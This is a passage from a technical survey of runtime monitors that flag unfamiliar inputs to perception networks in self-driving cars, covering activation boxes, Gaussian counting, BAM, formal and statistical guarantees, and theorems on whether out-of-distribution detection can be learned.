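Recording the smallest and largest value of each neuron keeps this information. Two groups proposed this independently in 2019. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues) uses the ranges as the assumption behind a safety proof for an Audi network. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling) uses them to detect images of classes the network was not trained on. Together, the ranges of all neurons in a layer form a box with one dimension per neuron. This box lies in the space of activations and is unrelated to the boxes that a detector draws on an image. Storing it takes two numbers per neuron, regardless of the amount of training data.

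Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four training cars produce the values (1, 5), (2, 6), (8, 1) and (9, 2). The first two cars might be seen from behind and the last two from the side. A mattress that the network labels "car" produces (5, 3.5).

| Monitor | Range of first neuron | Range of second neuron | Mattress at (5, 3.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 1 to 9 | 1 to 6 | Inside, so accepted |
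| Two boxes, first | 1 to 2 | 5 to 6 | Outside |
| Two boxes, second | 8 to 9 | 1 to 2 | Outside |

The single box accepts the mattress although no training car lies near it. Clustering the points first and drawing a box around each cluster shrinks the accepted area from 40 to 2. The mattress then lies outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects it.

A tighter single shape would not help if it is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The mattress lies exactly at the average of the four cars, and every convex shape around the cars contains that average. Cheng and colleagues also found single boxes too coarse in their work on the Audi network, and sometimes added bounds on the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons. Here the second value minus the first ranges from −7 to 4 for the cars and is −1.5 for the mattress, so the mattress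 passes this check too. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to these four cars would be zero for the mattress, which is the score of a perfectly typical input.

On/off patterns with a threshold of zero also accept the mattress, because both neurons are on for every point. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes one general construction for both kinds of monitor and also allows each neuron's average as the threshold. With that threshold, the cars give the patterns 01 and 10, and the mattress gives 00, which is new. However, a monitor with a tolerance of one bit would still accept the mattress.

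Henzinger and colleagues build separate boxes for each class from the activations of correctly classified training images. To build them, they group the activations with k-means, a method that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, and increase k until the fit barely improves. The monitor accepts an image if its activations lie in any box of the predicted class. If it covers several layers, the activations at every layer must meet this condition.

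Such a monitor never rejects an image it was built from. New images of a trained class can fall just outside a box, so the developer may need to enlarge it. On handwritten digits, with five known and five unknown classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms. The traffic-sign data had fewer than 1,000 images per class, too few to fill out the boxes, so Henzinger and colleagues used coarser clusters and enlarged every box by 10%. Street recordings probably also have too few images of rare classes such as trailers.

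Boxes also require much less computation than the alternatives. Checking 10,000 digit images took 2 seconds with boxes in four layers and 17 seconds with on/off patterns in one layer. For a layer of 84 neurons, the decision diagram ran out of memory on an 8 GB laptop. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add diagonal limits for every pair of neurons. Octagons in one layer took 121 seconds, yet they detected fewer unknown digits and raised more false alarms than boxes in four layers.

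### Counting neurons outside their usual range

A box rejects an image if even one neuron leaves its range, so large layers can cause many false alarms. If each of 1,000 neurons independently had a 0.1% chance of leaving its range on an ordinary image, 63% of ordinary images would raise an alarm. Real neurons depend on one another, so the actual figure would be lower, but a monitor on a large layer still needs to tolerate some neurons outside their ranges.

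One solution is to count how many neurons are outside their usual range. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, compute each neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ for each class, and use the interval from μ − kσ to μ + kσ as its usual range, with k close to 2. If the neuron's values follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, about 95% of them fall inside this interval. The monitor raises an alarm if too many neurons are outside their ranges.

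This monitor ignores how neurons vary together, which clustered boxes partly capture. But at similar false-alarm rates, it performed about as well as the boxes or better on most of the four image datasets from the earlier study, and it was clearly better on CIFAR-10. Later layers were more informative. On handwritten digits, monitoring the fifth layer alone detected 44.6% of the unknown digits, while monitoring the eighth alone detected 73.5%. Monitoring layers five to eight together detected 80.0%, with more false alarms than the eighth alone.

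Counting can fail, as the worked example shows. The intervals for the four cars run from −2.1 to 12.1 and from −0.6 to 7.6, and the mattress's activations fall inside both, so the mattress is accepted. The method detects an unfamiliar object only if the object moves many neurons' activations far from their means.

Hashemi and colleagues plotted the values of randomly chosen neurons and found that some followed a Gaussian closely and others only roughly. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues object to assuming a Gaussian and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only that at most 25% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, compared with 5% under the Gaussian assumption. The objection matters much less if the developer uses held-out images to set how high a count must be to trigger an alarm, because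 the intervals then determine only what the monitor counts.

### The PolyYolo experiment

In 2022, Hashemi and colleagues applied the counting method to PolyYolo, a smaller and more accurate variant of the YOLOv3 detector. They first had to drop the separate intervals for each class, because a pedestrian in a street image affects only a few neurons, and which neurons those are depends on where the pedestrian stands.

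In their place, they used one interval per neuron for all frames. Their justification is that recordings from similar areas share the general setting of a street, while objects change it only locally. The monitor works as follows:

1. Run 500 training images from Cityscapes, the dataset on which PolyYolo was trained, through the detector. Compute μ and σ for every neuron in the monitored layer.
2. For a frame x, compute the share of neurons outside their intervals: A(x) = (neurons outside μ ± kσ) / (neurons monitored).
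3. Compute A for another 100 Cityscapes images, which form the calibration set.
4. Rank a new frame's A among these 100 values to obtain a conformal p-value, and raise an alarm if it is 5% or less.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and about 500 are outside their intervals in a typical frame. If a new frame has 900 outside and only two calibration frames have at least that many, its p-value is 2% and the monitor raises an alarm. In the earlier classifier version, the developer had to set the required number of votes by hand.

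Hashemi and colleagues also tried calibration sets of 20 and 60 images. With only 20, many test frames clustered at p-values between 15% and 20%, so they settled on 100 images. They separately monitored the last two hidden layers, which are a batch normalisation layer followed by a leaky ReLU. The leaky ReLU keeps positive values and multiplies negative ones by 0.01.

The table shows how many of 100 images each version flagged. The noise and the attacks were applied to Cityscapes images. Impulse noise turns random pixels black or white. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that uses the network's gradients to change the pixels and disrupt the network's output.

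| Images | Leaky ReLU layer | Batch normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered Cityscapes | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Impulse noise, strength 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Impulse noise, strength 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| FGSM, strength 0.02 | 65 | 61 |
| FGSM, strength 0.04 | 92 | 89 |
| FGSM, strength 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
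| KITTI | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2 | 100 | 100 |

The monitor reliably detects heavy noise, which matters because people can barely see the noise that stops PolyYolo from finding anything. The weakest Gaussian noise already makes PolyYolo miss many objects, yet the monitor flags hardly more of these images than of unaltered ones. Hashemi and colleagues consider this less critical because PolyYolo still finds large objects, but the missed detections could still be dangerous because a distant pedestrian appears small in the image.

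They suggest that the leaky ReLU layer detects FGSM attacks better because it is closer to the output. The evidence is weak, since the two layers' detection results differ by at most four images in 100. A leaky ReLU is also reversible, so both layers contain the same information and differ only in where the intervals fall.

### Street scenes that all raised an alarm

The monitor flagged every image from KITTI and from Audi's driving dataset A2D2, although both show ordinary streets. Hashemi and colleagues count these images as OoD, which may well be right if OoD means a change in appearance. But the experiment did not measure whether PolyYolo failed on them, so the monitor may have rejected some frames in which PolyYolo found every car. A monitor that responds this strongly to the source of a recording is unreliable for judging whether a particular street contains anything unfamiliar.

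An alarm also gives no object or location, so the planner can't steer around anything.

The mattress may not trigger an alarm. Suppose it influences 100 of the 10,000 neurons and pushes all of them outside their intervals. Five of these would have been outside anyway, so the count rises from 500 to 595, which is within the normal range if ordinary frames vary between 300 and 800. Objects change a frame only locally, which justified using a single interval per neuron but is also a reason to expect the count to miss them.

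The experiment did not test whether the monitor detects an unknown object in a familiar scene, because every OoD image was noisy, attacked or from another dataset. A suitable test would keep the camera and street the same and add only an unknown object. Fishyscapes Static comes close because it pastes objects into Cityscapes scenes, but the pasting may leave traces that the monitor detects. So far, the results support using this monitor for image faults and attacks but not for lost cargo.

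### BAM: boxes for each detected object

Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BAM*, return to clustered boxes and apply them to each detected object. They use Faster R-CNN, whose box head computes a separate list of 1,024 activations for every candidate. Each list belongs to one object with one predicted class, so the monitor can keep the class information that the PolyYolo monitor had to discard. The developer builds it in four steps:

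1. Run the frozen detector on the training images and collect the activations of all sufficiently confident detections, grouped by predicted class.
2. Divide each class into clusters with k-means. The number of clusters is the number of detections divided by a chosen density ρ, rounded down.
3. Draw the smallest box around each cluster.
4. Enlarge the boxes until they accept 95% of ID detections, starting with the detections closest to a box.

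The distance in the fourth step is the sum of how far each activation falls outside its range. In the two-neuron example, the mattress at (5, 3.5) is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 from either box. In the vehicle, BAM rejects a detection if its activations lie outside every box for the predicted class.

The number of boxes can be large. For 700,000 detected cars, setting ρ = 100 would give 7,000 boxes, or about 14 million stored numbers. A nearest-neighbour monitor that stored every car's activations would need about 717 million.

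Wu and colleagues compared BAM with the retraining method VOS, which models each class as a single Gaussian cluster. They argue that a class may form several clusters, as in the example of cars seen from two sides. The backbones are ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and RegNetX. The table gives FPR95, as in the other box benchmarks.

| ID dataset and backbone | Monitor | MS-COCO | OpenImages | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
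| BDD100K, ResNet-50 | VOS | 48.9% | 41.9% | 53.6% |
| BDD100K, ResNet-50 | BAM | 37.8% | 31.3% | 47.6% |
| BDD100K, ResNet-101 | VOS | 37.3% | 21.3% | 45.7% |
| BDD100K, ResNet-101 | BAM | 23.4% | 8.5% | 32.5% |
| BDD100K, RegNetX | VOS | 42.9% | 34.2% | 46.8% |
| BDD100K, RegNetX | BAM | 38.9% | 26.7% | 47.7% |
| KITTI, ResNet-50 | VOS | 16.0% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| KITTI, ResNet-50 | BAM | 3.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
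| KITTI, ResNet-101 | VOS | 6.1% | 2.4% | 14.5% |
| KITTI, ResNet-101 | BAM | 4.2% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| KITTI, RegNetX | VOS | 12.5% | 5.5% | 14.9% |
| KITTI, RegNetX | BAM | 7.5% | 5.1% | 9.9% |

BAM has the lower FPR95 in 16 of the 18 comparisons and needs no retraining. Changing ρ between 100 and 300 made little difference. The monitor added 0.3 milliseconds to a detection time of 40.8 milliseconds on KITTI. On BDD100K, with 7,000 boxes for cars and 1,000 candidates per image, it added 9 milliseconds to a detection time of 85.4 milliseconds.

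PLUM probably does better still. With BDD100K and a ResNet-50 backbone, its FPR95 was 24.4% on MS-COCO and 13.9% on OpenImages. The two studies used different trained detectors, but their results for VOS were fairly close. The choice of layer may explain much of the gap. BAM uses activations from the box head. Lee and colleagues found that familiar and unfamiliar objects are harder to separate there than in the last backbone stage. An obvious next test would be to build clustered boxes around the backbone features.

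Like SAFE, BAM may partly be detecting the source of the images, and Wu and colleagues did not check how it scores background patches. The very low figures on KITTI should therefore be treated with caution, especially as the PolyYolo monitor showed how easily an image's source can be identified from activations.

Like other box scores, BAM can't help if the detector misses the mattress. Moving it to YOLO is difficult because YOLO predicts from a grid of cells and has no box head. Wu and colleagues suggest a separate monitor for each cell, which they call a brute-force solution, but cells that rarely contain a bicycle would then have few examples for building a bicycle box. Another open problem is a candidate region that contains two objects, such as a mattress leaning against a parked car.

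### Graded scores and position-independent summaries

*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines Gaussian intervals with clustered boxes. In the two-neuron example, Gaussian intervals for each cluster would reject the mattress, which the intervals for all four cars together accepted.

Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS), which Yahiaoui and colleagues published in March 2026, replaces a box's yes-or-no decision with a score. For each box of a class, it counts how many activations fall outside their ranges, and it uses the lowest count as the score. A variant adds up how far the activations fall outside their ranges instead of counting them. If the predicted class is uncertain, BBAS can average the scores of all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. A developer can rank the result on a calibration set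 like any other score.

BBAS also addresses the problem that a pedestrian activates different neurons at different positions in the image. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, and the responses of one filter form a channel. For each channel, BBAS records only the lowest and highest responses and the share of positions where the response is positive. These three numbers change little when an object moves. BBAS uses only the shares for clustering, which avoids grouping points in a space with far more dimensions.

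Yahiaoui and colleagues tested how many layers to include, using classifiers trained on small photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, adding the last three convolutional layers of each block to the final features raised AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% on images very different from the ID data, but lowered it from 79.6% to 77.1% on similar images. They explain that similar images share edges and textures with the training data, so earlier layers add noise.

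The tests covered only image classification. In a detector, BBAS could summarise the channels over the whole frame or inside each predicted box. A whole-frame maximum might pick up a strong response to the mattress that would barely change a count over all neurons, but an unusual shop window could raise the same maximum. Summarising each box separately would avoid that confusion and show which object caused the alarm.

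## What can be proved about a monitor

Researchers in formal methods usually derive a monitor from a written requirement and prove that the monitor raises an alarm exactly when the system breaks that requirement. Perception networks have no such requirement, so the proofs available for their monitors cover much less.

### Monitors generated from a formula

Consider the requirement that a vehicle must begin to slow within half a second of every brake request. Engineers can write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events:

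always (brake request → deceleration within 0.5 s).

A generator can translate this formula into a small program. At ten sensor readings per second, the program starts a counter at each brake request, stops it when the sensor measures deceleration, and raises an alarm if the counter reaches five. If the sensors work, the program raises an alarm if and only if the brakes have violated the requirement.

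A matching requirement for an object detector might be:

always (pedestrian within 20 metres → box labelled "pedestrian" around her).

The monitor can check the right-hand side by reading the detector's list, but it cannot evaluate the left-hand side because no ground truth is available on the road and nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) calls the correctness of perception models "hard if not impossible to specify". Temporal-logic rules about the detector's own output avoid this problem, but they test whether the output is consistent, not whether it is true.

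The operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to operate, is also hard to write down. Cheng and colleagues note that a formal description is usually incomplete, and that the rest is implicit in the recorded data. A written description therefore covers more than the engineers intend. For example, "dry urban road, daylight, below 50 km/h" includes every street the developers had in mind, but also a street with a mattress in the lane.

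In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that a monitor for conventional software compares behaviour with a specification, while a monitor for a neural network has only samples and must predict from them whether the current input is safe.

Hsieh and colleagues set a requirement for the whole vehicle, that it stays between the lane markings, so they don't have to define a lane in pixels, which is hard. They replace the camera and network with a simple model that returns a set of possible estimates for each true position. They use regression on simulated data to find the centre of the set, and analyse the steering software to find how large the set can be before the vehicle might leave the lane. For example, if the vehicle is 0.50 metres from the lane centre, the network typically estimates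 0.45 metres, and the steering can tolerate an error of 0.20 metres either side of that estimate, the set runs from 0.25 to 0.65 metres.

A program checker can prove that the vehicle stays in its lane if every estimate lies in the set for the current position. Whether the real network's estimates lie in these sets must be measured. In simulations by Hsieh and colleagues, the match exceeded 90% under some conditions but was poor in parts of the state space. The proof's application to the real vehicle therefore depends on measurements that cover only the simulated conditions.

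### What an alarm proves

The simplest proof is for the activation monitors described in the previous section. Their stored set contains the activations of every training input, so if a monitor raises an alarm, no training input produced the activations that triggered it.

This proof requires only that the set is complete and that the vehicle runs the same version of the network, with no assumption about how activations are distributed. Monitors that count neurons outside Gaussian intervals have no such guarantee, since a training frame can exceed the permitted count. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* presents the guarantee as an advantage for certification, because an engineer can explain to an inspector exactly what an alarm means.

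An alarm does not prove that the network's output is wrong, and the absence of an alarm proves even less, because a monitor whose set contains every possible activation satisfies the guarantee and never raises an alarm. In the earlier two-neuron example, the single box around the four cars also satisfies the guarantee, but it accepts the mattress.

### Proving that small changes raise no alarm

The same paper reports that enclosure monitors raised too many false alarms on a laboratory race track, where the light changed slightly during the day. Its remedy is to build the stored set from ranges of activations instead of single values:

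1. Choose a layer, which may be the input image itself, and a maximum change Δ.
2. For each training input, allow every value in that layer to rise or fall by up to Δ.
3. Compute a lower and an upper bound for each monitored neuron under all these changes.
4. Enlarge the stored set until it contains all the bounds.

Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b + 1, and a training image gives a = 3 and b = 2, so the neuron's value is 5. If a and b can each vary by Δ = 0.1, the lowest possible value is 2 × 2.9 − 2.1 + 1 = 4.7 and the highest is 5.3, and the monitor stores this range. For on/off patterns, a neuron whose range includes values on both sides of the threshold could be on or off, so the monitor stores both patterns.

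The resulting guarantee is that the monitor raises no alarm if every value in the chosen layer is within Δ of the corresponding value for some training input. In a laboratory test with a network that computed waypoints for the vehicle from camera images, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of ordinary images. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten frames per second, false alarms would occur about once every 80 seconds instead of once every 16, which is still far too often for a passenger.

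Bounds computed layer by layer can also be much wider than the true range. If two neurons always have the same value, their difference is always zero, but a method that bounds each neuron separately gives a range from −2Δ to 2Δ. Such errors accumulate over many layers and enlarge the stored set, which makes it more likely to contain the mattress. Some monitors in the laboratory test raised no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised any alarm.

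The guarantee can even reduce safety. An FGSM attack changes each pixel by at most a fixed amount. If that amount is no larger than Δ and the developer applied Δ to the input image, the monitor will provably raise no alarm for an attacked training image, even if the attack makes the detector miss every car. Developers should therefore choose a Δ no larger than the changes the detector can withstand.

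### Verifying the layers behind the monitor

Silence becomes more informative if the developer also proves something about the rest of the network. Cheng and colleagues describe an approach called assume-guarantee verification. It cuts the network at the monitored layer and checks whether any activations within the monitor's ranges could lead to an unsafe output:

Does any v with m₁ ≤ v₁ ≤ M₁, …, m_d ≤ v_d ≤ M_d make the later layers return an unsafe output?

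Here m and M are the smallest and largest values that the monitor accepts for each neuron. If a solver proves that no such v exists, every input that passes the monitor produces an output outside the unsafe set. The proof assumes that the activations are within these ranges. The monitor checks this on every frame, and the proof does not apply to frames that raise an alarm.

The ranges in the two-neuron example were 1 to 9 and 1 to 6. Suppose the later layers subtract the second activation from the first to get a steering angle in degrees, and any angle above 7.5 is unsafe. The activations (9, 1) are within both ranges and give 8 degrees, so the proof fails, although no training image gave more than 7. Splitting the data into two boxes does not help, because one of them still contains (9, 1). But if the monitor also checks that the difference between the neurons stays within its recorded range,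 the largest accepted angle is 7 degrees and the proof succeeds. An extra limit can help verification even if it does not help the monitor reject the mattress.

Cutting the network also makes verification feasible, because the solver doesn't have to process the millions of pixels or the layers before the cut. Bensalem and colleagues report that methods that compute approximate bounds can handle up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while modern perception networks have millions.

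For a detector, the harder task is to define an unsafe output. An empty list of detections is dangerous if a mattress blocks the lane but correct if the lane is clear, so the list alone cannot be classed as safe or unsafe. A developer could prove other properties, such as that the label stays the same within a region of activations. In a Faster R-CNN, each class logit is a weighted sum of the last 1,024 activations, so a developer could use simple arithmetic to prove that the "car" logit is the highest everywhere inside one of BAM's boxes for cars. This would not prove that the object is a car, because the same proof would guarantee the label "car" for a mattress whose activations lay in the box.

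### Bounds estimated from samples

Statistical guarantees accept that a monitor will sometimes be wrong and limit how often. A common form is the PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct":

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

The error rate is the share of future inputs that the monitor misjudges, and δ limits the risk that an unrepresentative sample makes the monitor look better than it is. The bound assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample.

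*PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2022) bounds the detection error on unfamiliar input for a monitor based on a variational autoencoder. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent values, and is trained so that these follow a simple distribution. Prashant and Easwaran constrain the latent values, draw samples from the distribution and measure the error when samples violate the constraints. This gives an error bound ε at a confidence level that the user chooses. They checked the bound on images from the driving simulator CARLA.

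Drawing latent samples is much easier than collecting unusual objects, but the result describes only the distribution that produced the samples. It applies to mattresses on real roads only if the network compresses them into values that the sampling covers in realistic proportions, which nobody can confirm without real examples.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that stores boxes of activations from both correct and incorrect decisions. It accepts a new decision if the activations fall in a box of correct ones and rejects it if they fall in a box of incorrect ones. They want guarantees on two levels:

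- Within each box, a bound on how often the monitor misjudges a decision.
- Across all boxes, a bound on how often the monitor is wrong about whether a future input belongs in one of them.

If 100 new detections fall in a box and the monitor judges all of them correctly, its error rate in that box is below 3% with 95% confidence. The detections must be new because the developer drew the box around the old ones. BAM used 7,000 boxes for cars alone, so at 95% confidence per box, up to 350 of these bounds could be wrong on average. To have 95% confidence that all 7,000 bounds hold, the limit for a box with 100 correct judgements must rise from 3% to about 11%.

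Bensalem and colleagues leave deriving a combined bound for the whole monitored network to future work. Such a bound would still depend on the choice of distribution, and they define the final guarantee over the inputs that the vehicle meets in operation, nearly all of which are ordinary. If one frame in a million shows a mattress in the lane, a monitor that misses every mattress adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the overall error rate. A limit on missed unknown objects therefore has to be measured on those objects alone.

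### How many unknown objects a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 unknown objects. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of testing n independent objects without a miss would be 0.9999ⁿ. The test is convincing once this chance is at most 5%:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 unknown objects without a miss, or about 47,400 if the plan allows one miss. Weaker claims require far fewer objects, with 299 and no misses enough for a limit of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%.

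Existing test sets are far too small to prove that a monitor's miss rate is very low. Ilyas and colleagues compared detectors on LostAndFound, using 1,928 unknown objects, and the best detector missed 683. Even if a detector had found all 1,928 and the objects were independent, the result would only show a miss rate below 0.16%.

Because repeated frames of one mattress are not independent, the developer needs about 30,000 different objects in different scenes. A simulator could produce that many, but the bound would then apply to simulated objects.

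The larger difficulty is that the test objects must come from the distribution of unknown objects that vehicles will meet, which nobody can specify. If fewer than 1 in 10,000 test objects is a mattress, a monitor can miss every mattress and still meet the limit. A developer who collected test objects near furniture shops would get a very different miss rate for the same monitor.

Combining two independent systems would reduce the number of objects needed to show a low miss rate. If a camera monitor and a LiDAR each miss 1 in 1,000 unknown objects, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same object once in a million. Showing a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 for each takes about 3,000 objects, while showing one in a million directly takes about 3 million. But a low, grey mattress at a distance is difficult for both sensors. If the two systems always miss the same objects, the combined miss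 rate is still 1 in 1,000. Bensalem and colleagues therefore argue that a proof about the whole vehicle can use an average error rate for perception only if perception failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, the proof needs a guarantee for each individual input.

### Monitors learned in simulation

A simulator can supply both the ground truth and the formal requirement that are missing on the road. According to Cheng and colleagues, one group uses this to learn a monitor for the operational design domain. The method treats the trained driving system as a black box and works in a loop:

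1. Write a safety requirement in temporal logic. It may refer to facts that only the simulator knows, such as the true distance to an obstacle.
2. Run the system in many simulated scenes and record whether it meets the requirement.
3. Train a decision tree to predict violations from information that will also be available in the vehicle.
4. Search for scenes in which the tree is wrong, simulate more scenes like them and train again.

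The tree might learn, for example, that the system tends to leave its lane in heavy rain at dusk. Such a rule describes when the vehicle is safe more directly than resemblance to the training data does. It also doesn't require defining "pedestrian" in pixels, because the simulator placed the pedestrian in the scene. However, the tree can learn only from scenes the simulator generates, so it may never learn about a mattress in the lane if the developers did not include one. Its accuracy on real roads also depends on how closely the simulation resembles them.

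In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead learn a hidden Markov model of how the vehicle and its surroundings change over time. In such a model, the true state changes probabilistically and the monitor receives only uncertain observations of it. Because a limited number of simulated runs cannot determine the probabilities exactly, the model stores an interval for each one. The monitor then reports the highest risk compatible with these intervals and the observations so far.

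Suppose the learned probability that an obstacle blocks the lane is between 0.1% and 0.5%. The detector returns an empty list for 70% of blocked lanes and 98% of clear ones. After an empty list, the highest compatible probability of a blocked lane is

0.005 × 0.70 / (0.005 × 0.70 + 0.995 × 0.98) = 0.36%.

With the lower end of the interval, it would be 0.07%. The monitor reports 0.36%.

Skurka and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, such a monitor is cautious, meaning that it never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor would. They also prove that the computation takes polynomial time in the length of the observation sequence, and that the learned model converges to an optimal one as refinement continues. On benchmarks for autonomous systems, the method was safer and more accurate than monitors learned directly from observations with the same amount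 of data.

The proof no longer applies if the intervals are wrong. If the true share of blocked lanes is 2%, the risk after an empty list is 1.4%, about four times what the monitor reports. Convergence does not rule out such an error after a finite number of simulated runs. Skurka and colleagues also assume that the developer knows all the states and which transitions between them are possible. Physics largely determines these for lane keeping, but listing everything that could lie on a road is much harder.

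### When no algorithm can succeed

All these monitors depend on assumptions about input that the developer has not seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, a better algorithm cannot remove the need for such assumptions.

In this setting, an algorithm receives only ID examples for training, and a share α of the test inputs is OoD. OoD detection is learnable for a family of distributions if, given enough ID data, one algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every pair of ID and OoD distributions in the family.

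A monitor makes errors if ID and OoD inputs can look the same. Suppose 20% of ID objects are parked cars under tarpaulins, 20% of OoD objects are stacks of pallets under tarpaulins, and the two are indistinguishable. Suppose also that the monitor classifies all other objects correctly. The only remaining choice is whether it should accept objects under tarpaulins.

| Share of OoD objects, α | Error if it accepts tarpaulins | Error if it rejects them |
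|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 18% | 2% |

The right choice depends on α, and ID data contain no information about α. Whatever the algorithm chooses, its result will be far from the best possible for some value of α, even with more ID data.

Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable problem must meet:

lowest total error = (1 − α) × lowest ID error + α × lowest OoD error.

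A monitor that accepts everything makes no ID errors, and one that rejects everything makes no OoD errors, so the right-hand side is zero. In the example, the left-hand side is 0.2 times the smaller of α and 1 − α, which is above zero whenever both kinds of object occur.

OoD detection can remain unlearnable even if ID and OoD inputs never look the same. Fang and colleagues proved this, under mild conditions, for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which generally include networks of a fixed size. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a family can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension means that enough data will lead to a good classifier, but this does not hold for OoD detection.

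In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the result by removing all limits on the type of classifier. They explain that any finite set of training examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between ID and OoD. An algorithm that accepts inputs lying between its training examples may accept OoD inputs, and one that rejects them may reject most new ID inputs. For every algorithm, some pair of distributions gives an expected error of at least α(1 − α), which is 25% if half the inputs are OoD.

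Fang and colleagues proved that, when ID and OoD inputs do not overlap, a large enough fully connected network makes OoD detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. But even in the simplest case, with one ID class, the family of classifiers must contain almost every possible way of dividing the inputs. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million different values, a number with more than 4.3 million digits, so no real network could represent all the divisions.

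Measuring AUROC instead of the error rate does not avoid the problem either, although AUROC does not depend on α. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar limits for it. For a family of scores with VC dimension d, learning fails, again under a mild condition, if the number of possible inputs is at least

(28d + 14) × log(14d + 7).

For d equal to one million, this is about 460 million inputs, vastly fewer than the number of possible images.

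These theorems concern success on every distribution in a very broad family. They rule out a proof that a monitor trained only on ID data will detect whatever appears on the road. They do not show that a particular monitor will miss a particular object, such as a mattress, and they are compatible with good benchmark results.

### Assumptions that make the problem learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri also examined which additional assumptions make two kinds of success possible. In uniform learning, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm eventually reaches the required accuracy, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution. All the cases in the table assume that ID and OoD inputs do not overlap.

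| Additional assumption | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates ID from OoD | Yes | Only if the extent of the ID region has a known limit |
| The density of ID or of OoD inputs changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Yes | Only if the extent of the ID region has a known limit |
| The ID region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
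| The ID region is convex and its inputs have a density | Yes | No |

If the gap is larger than τ, the algorithm accepts every input within distance τ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an OoD input, because none lies that close to the ID region, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. This is the nearest-neighbour score with one neighbour and a threshold at distance τ, so the theorem supports a method that developers already use.

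The number of examples needed can still be impractically large. If the ID region is ten times as wide as τ in every direction, covering it takes roughly 10 examples in one dimension, 100 in two and 10ⁿ in n. Detector features with 2,048 numbers would need about 10²⁰⁴⁸ examples if all the numbers varied freely. Real features probably vary in far fewer directions, which may be why nearest-neighbour methods work, but the theorem does not establish how many.

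The developer must also know τ, that is, how closely an unknown object can resemble a trained class. PLUM accepted a zebra as a horse, which shows that the gap between an unknown object and a trained class can be very small. Relying on convexity is no safer, because any convex region that contains the four cars in the two-neuron example also contains the mattress.

Fang and colleagues give a condition for the more realistic case of a finite number of ID datasets. For each ID distribution, a single classifier must come close to the lowest possible error both on ID inputs and on every OoD distribution in the family. If the inputs are bounded, this condition is necessary and sufficient. But checking it requires a description of the OoD distributions, which the developer lacks.

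The theory also helps explain why benchmark results can be much better than the impossibility theorems suggest. Fang and colleagues show that "far" OoD detection, in which a gap separates in-distribution from OoD inputs, is learnable with suitable classifiers. This is the case when, for example, both the labels and the style of the images differ. If the labels or styles are similar, the inputs may overlap, and the task may then be unlearnable. The box benchmarks are close to the far case because their OoD photographs come from other collections. Detecting a mattress filmed by the vehicle's own camera is further from that case, so a high score on those benchmarks is weak evidence that the assumptions hold in driving.

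### Deterministic or statistical guarantees

A deterministic guarantee covers every input that meets its condition, regardless of how often such inputs occur. This matters for deliberate attacks because an attacker chooses the input. Proving the guarantee requires no sample of unknown objects, and a second team can check the proof. Enclosure, robust construction and verification of the later layers provide such guarantees.

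Bensalem and colleagues favour statistical guarantees because they think the environment is too uncertain for a deterministic guarantee that an AI-based system never fails. They also consider a perfect neural network for a real application unlikely, since testers find failures in these networks so easily. A monitor could make the network safe by rejecting every input, but the vehicle would never move. A useful monitor must therefore allow some risk, which only a statistical statement can quantify.

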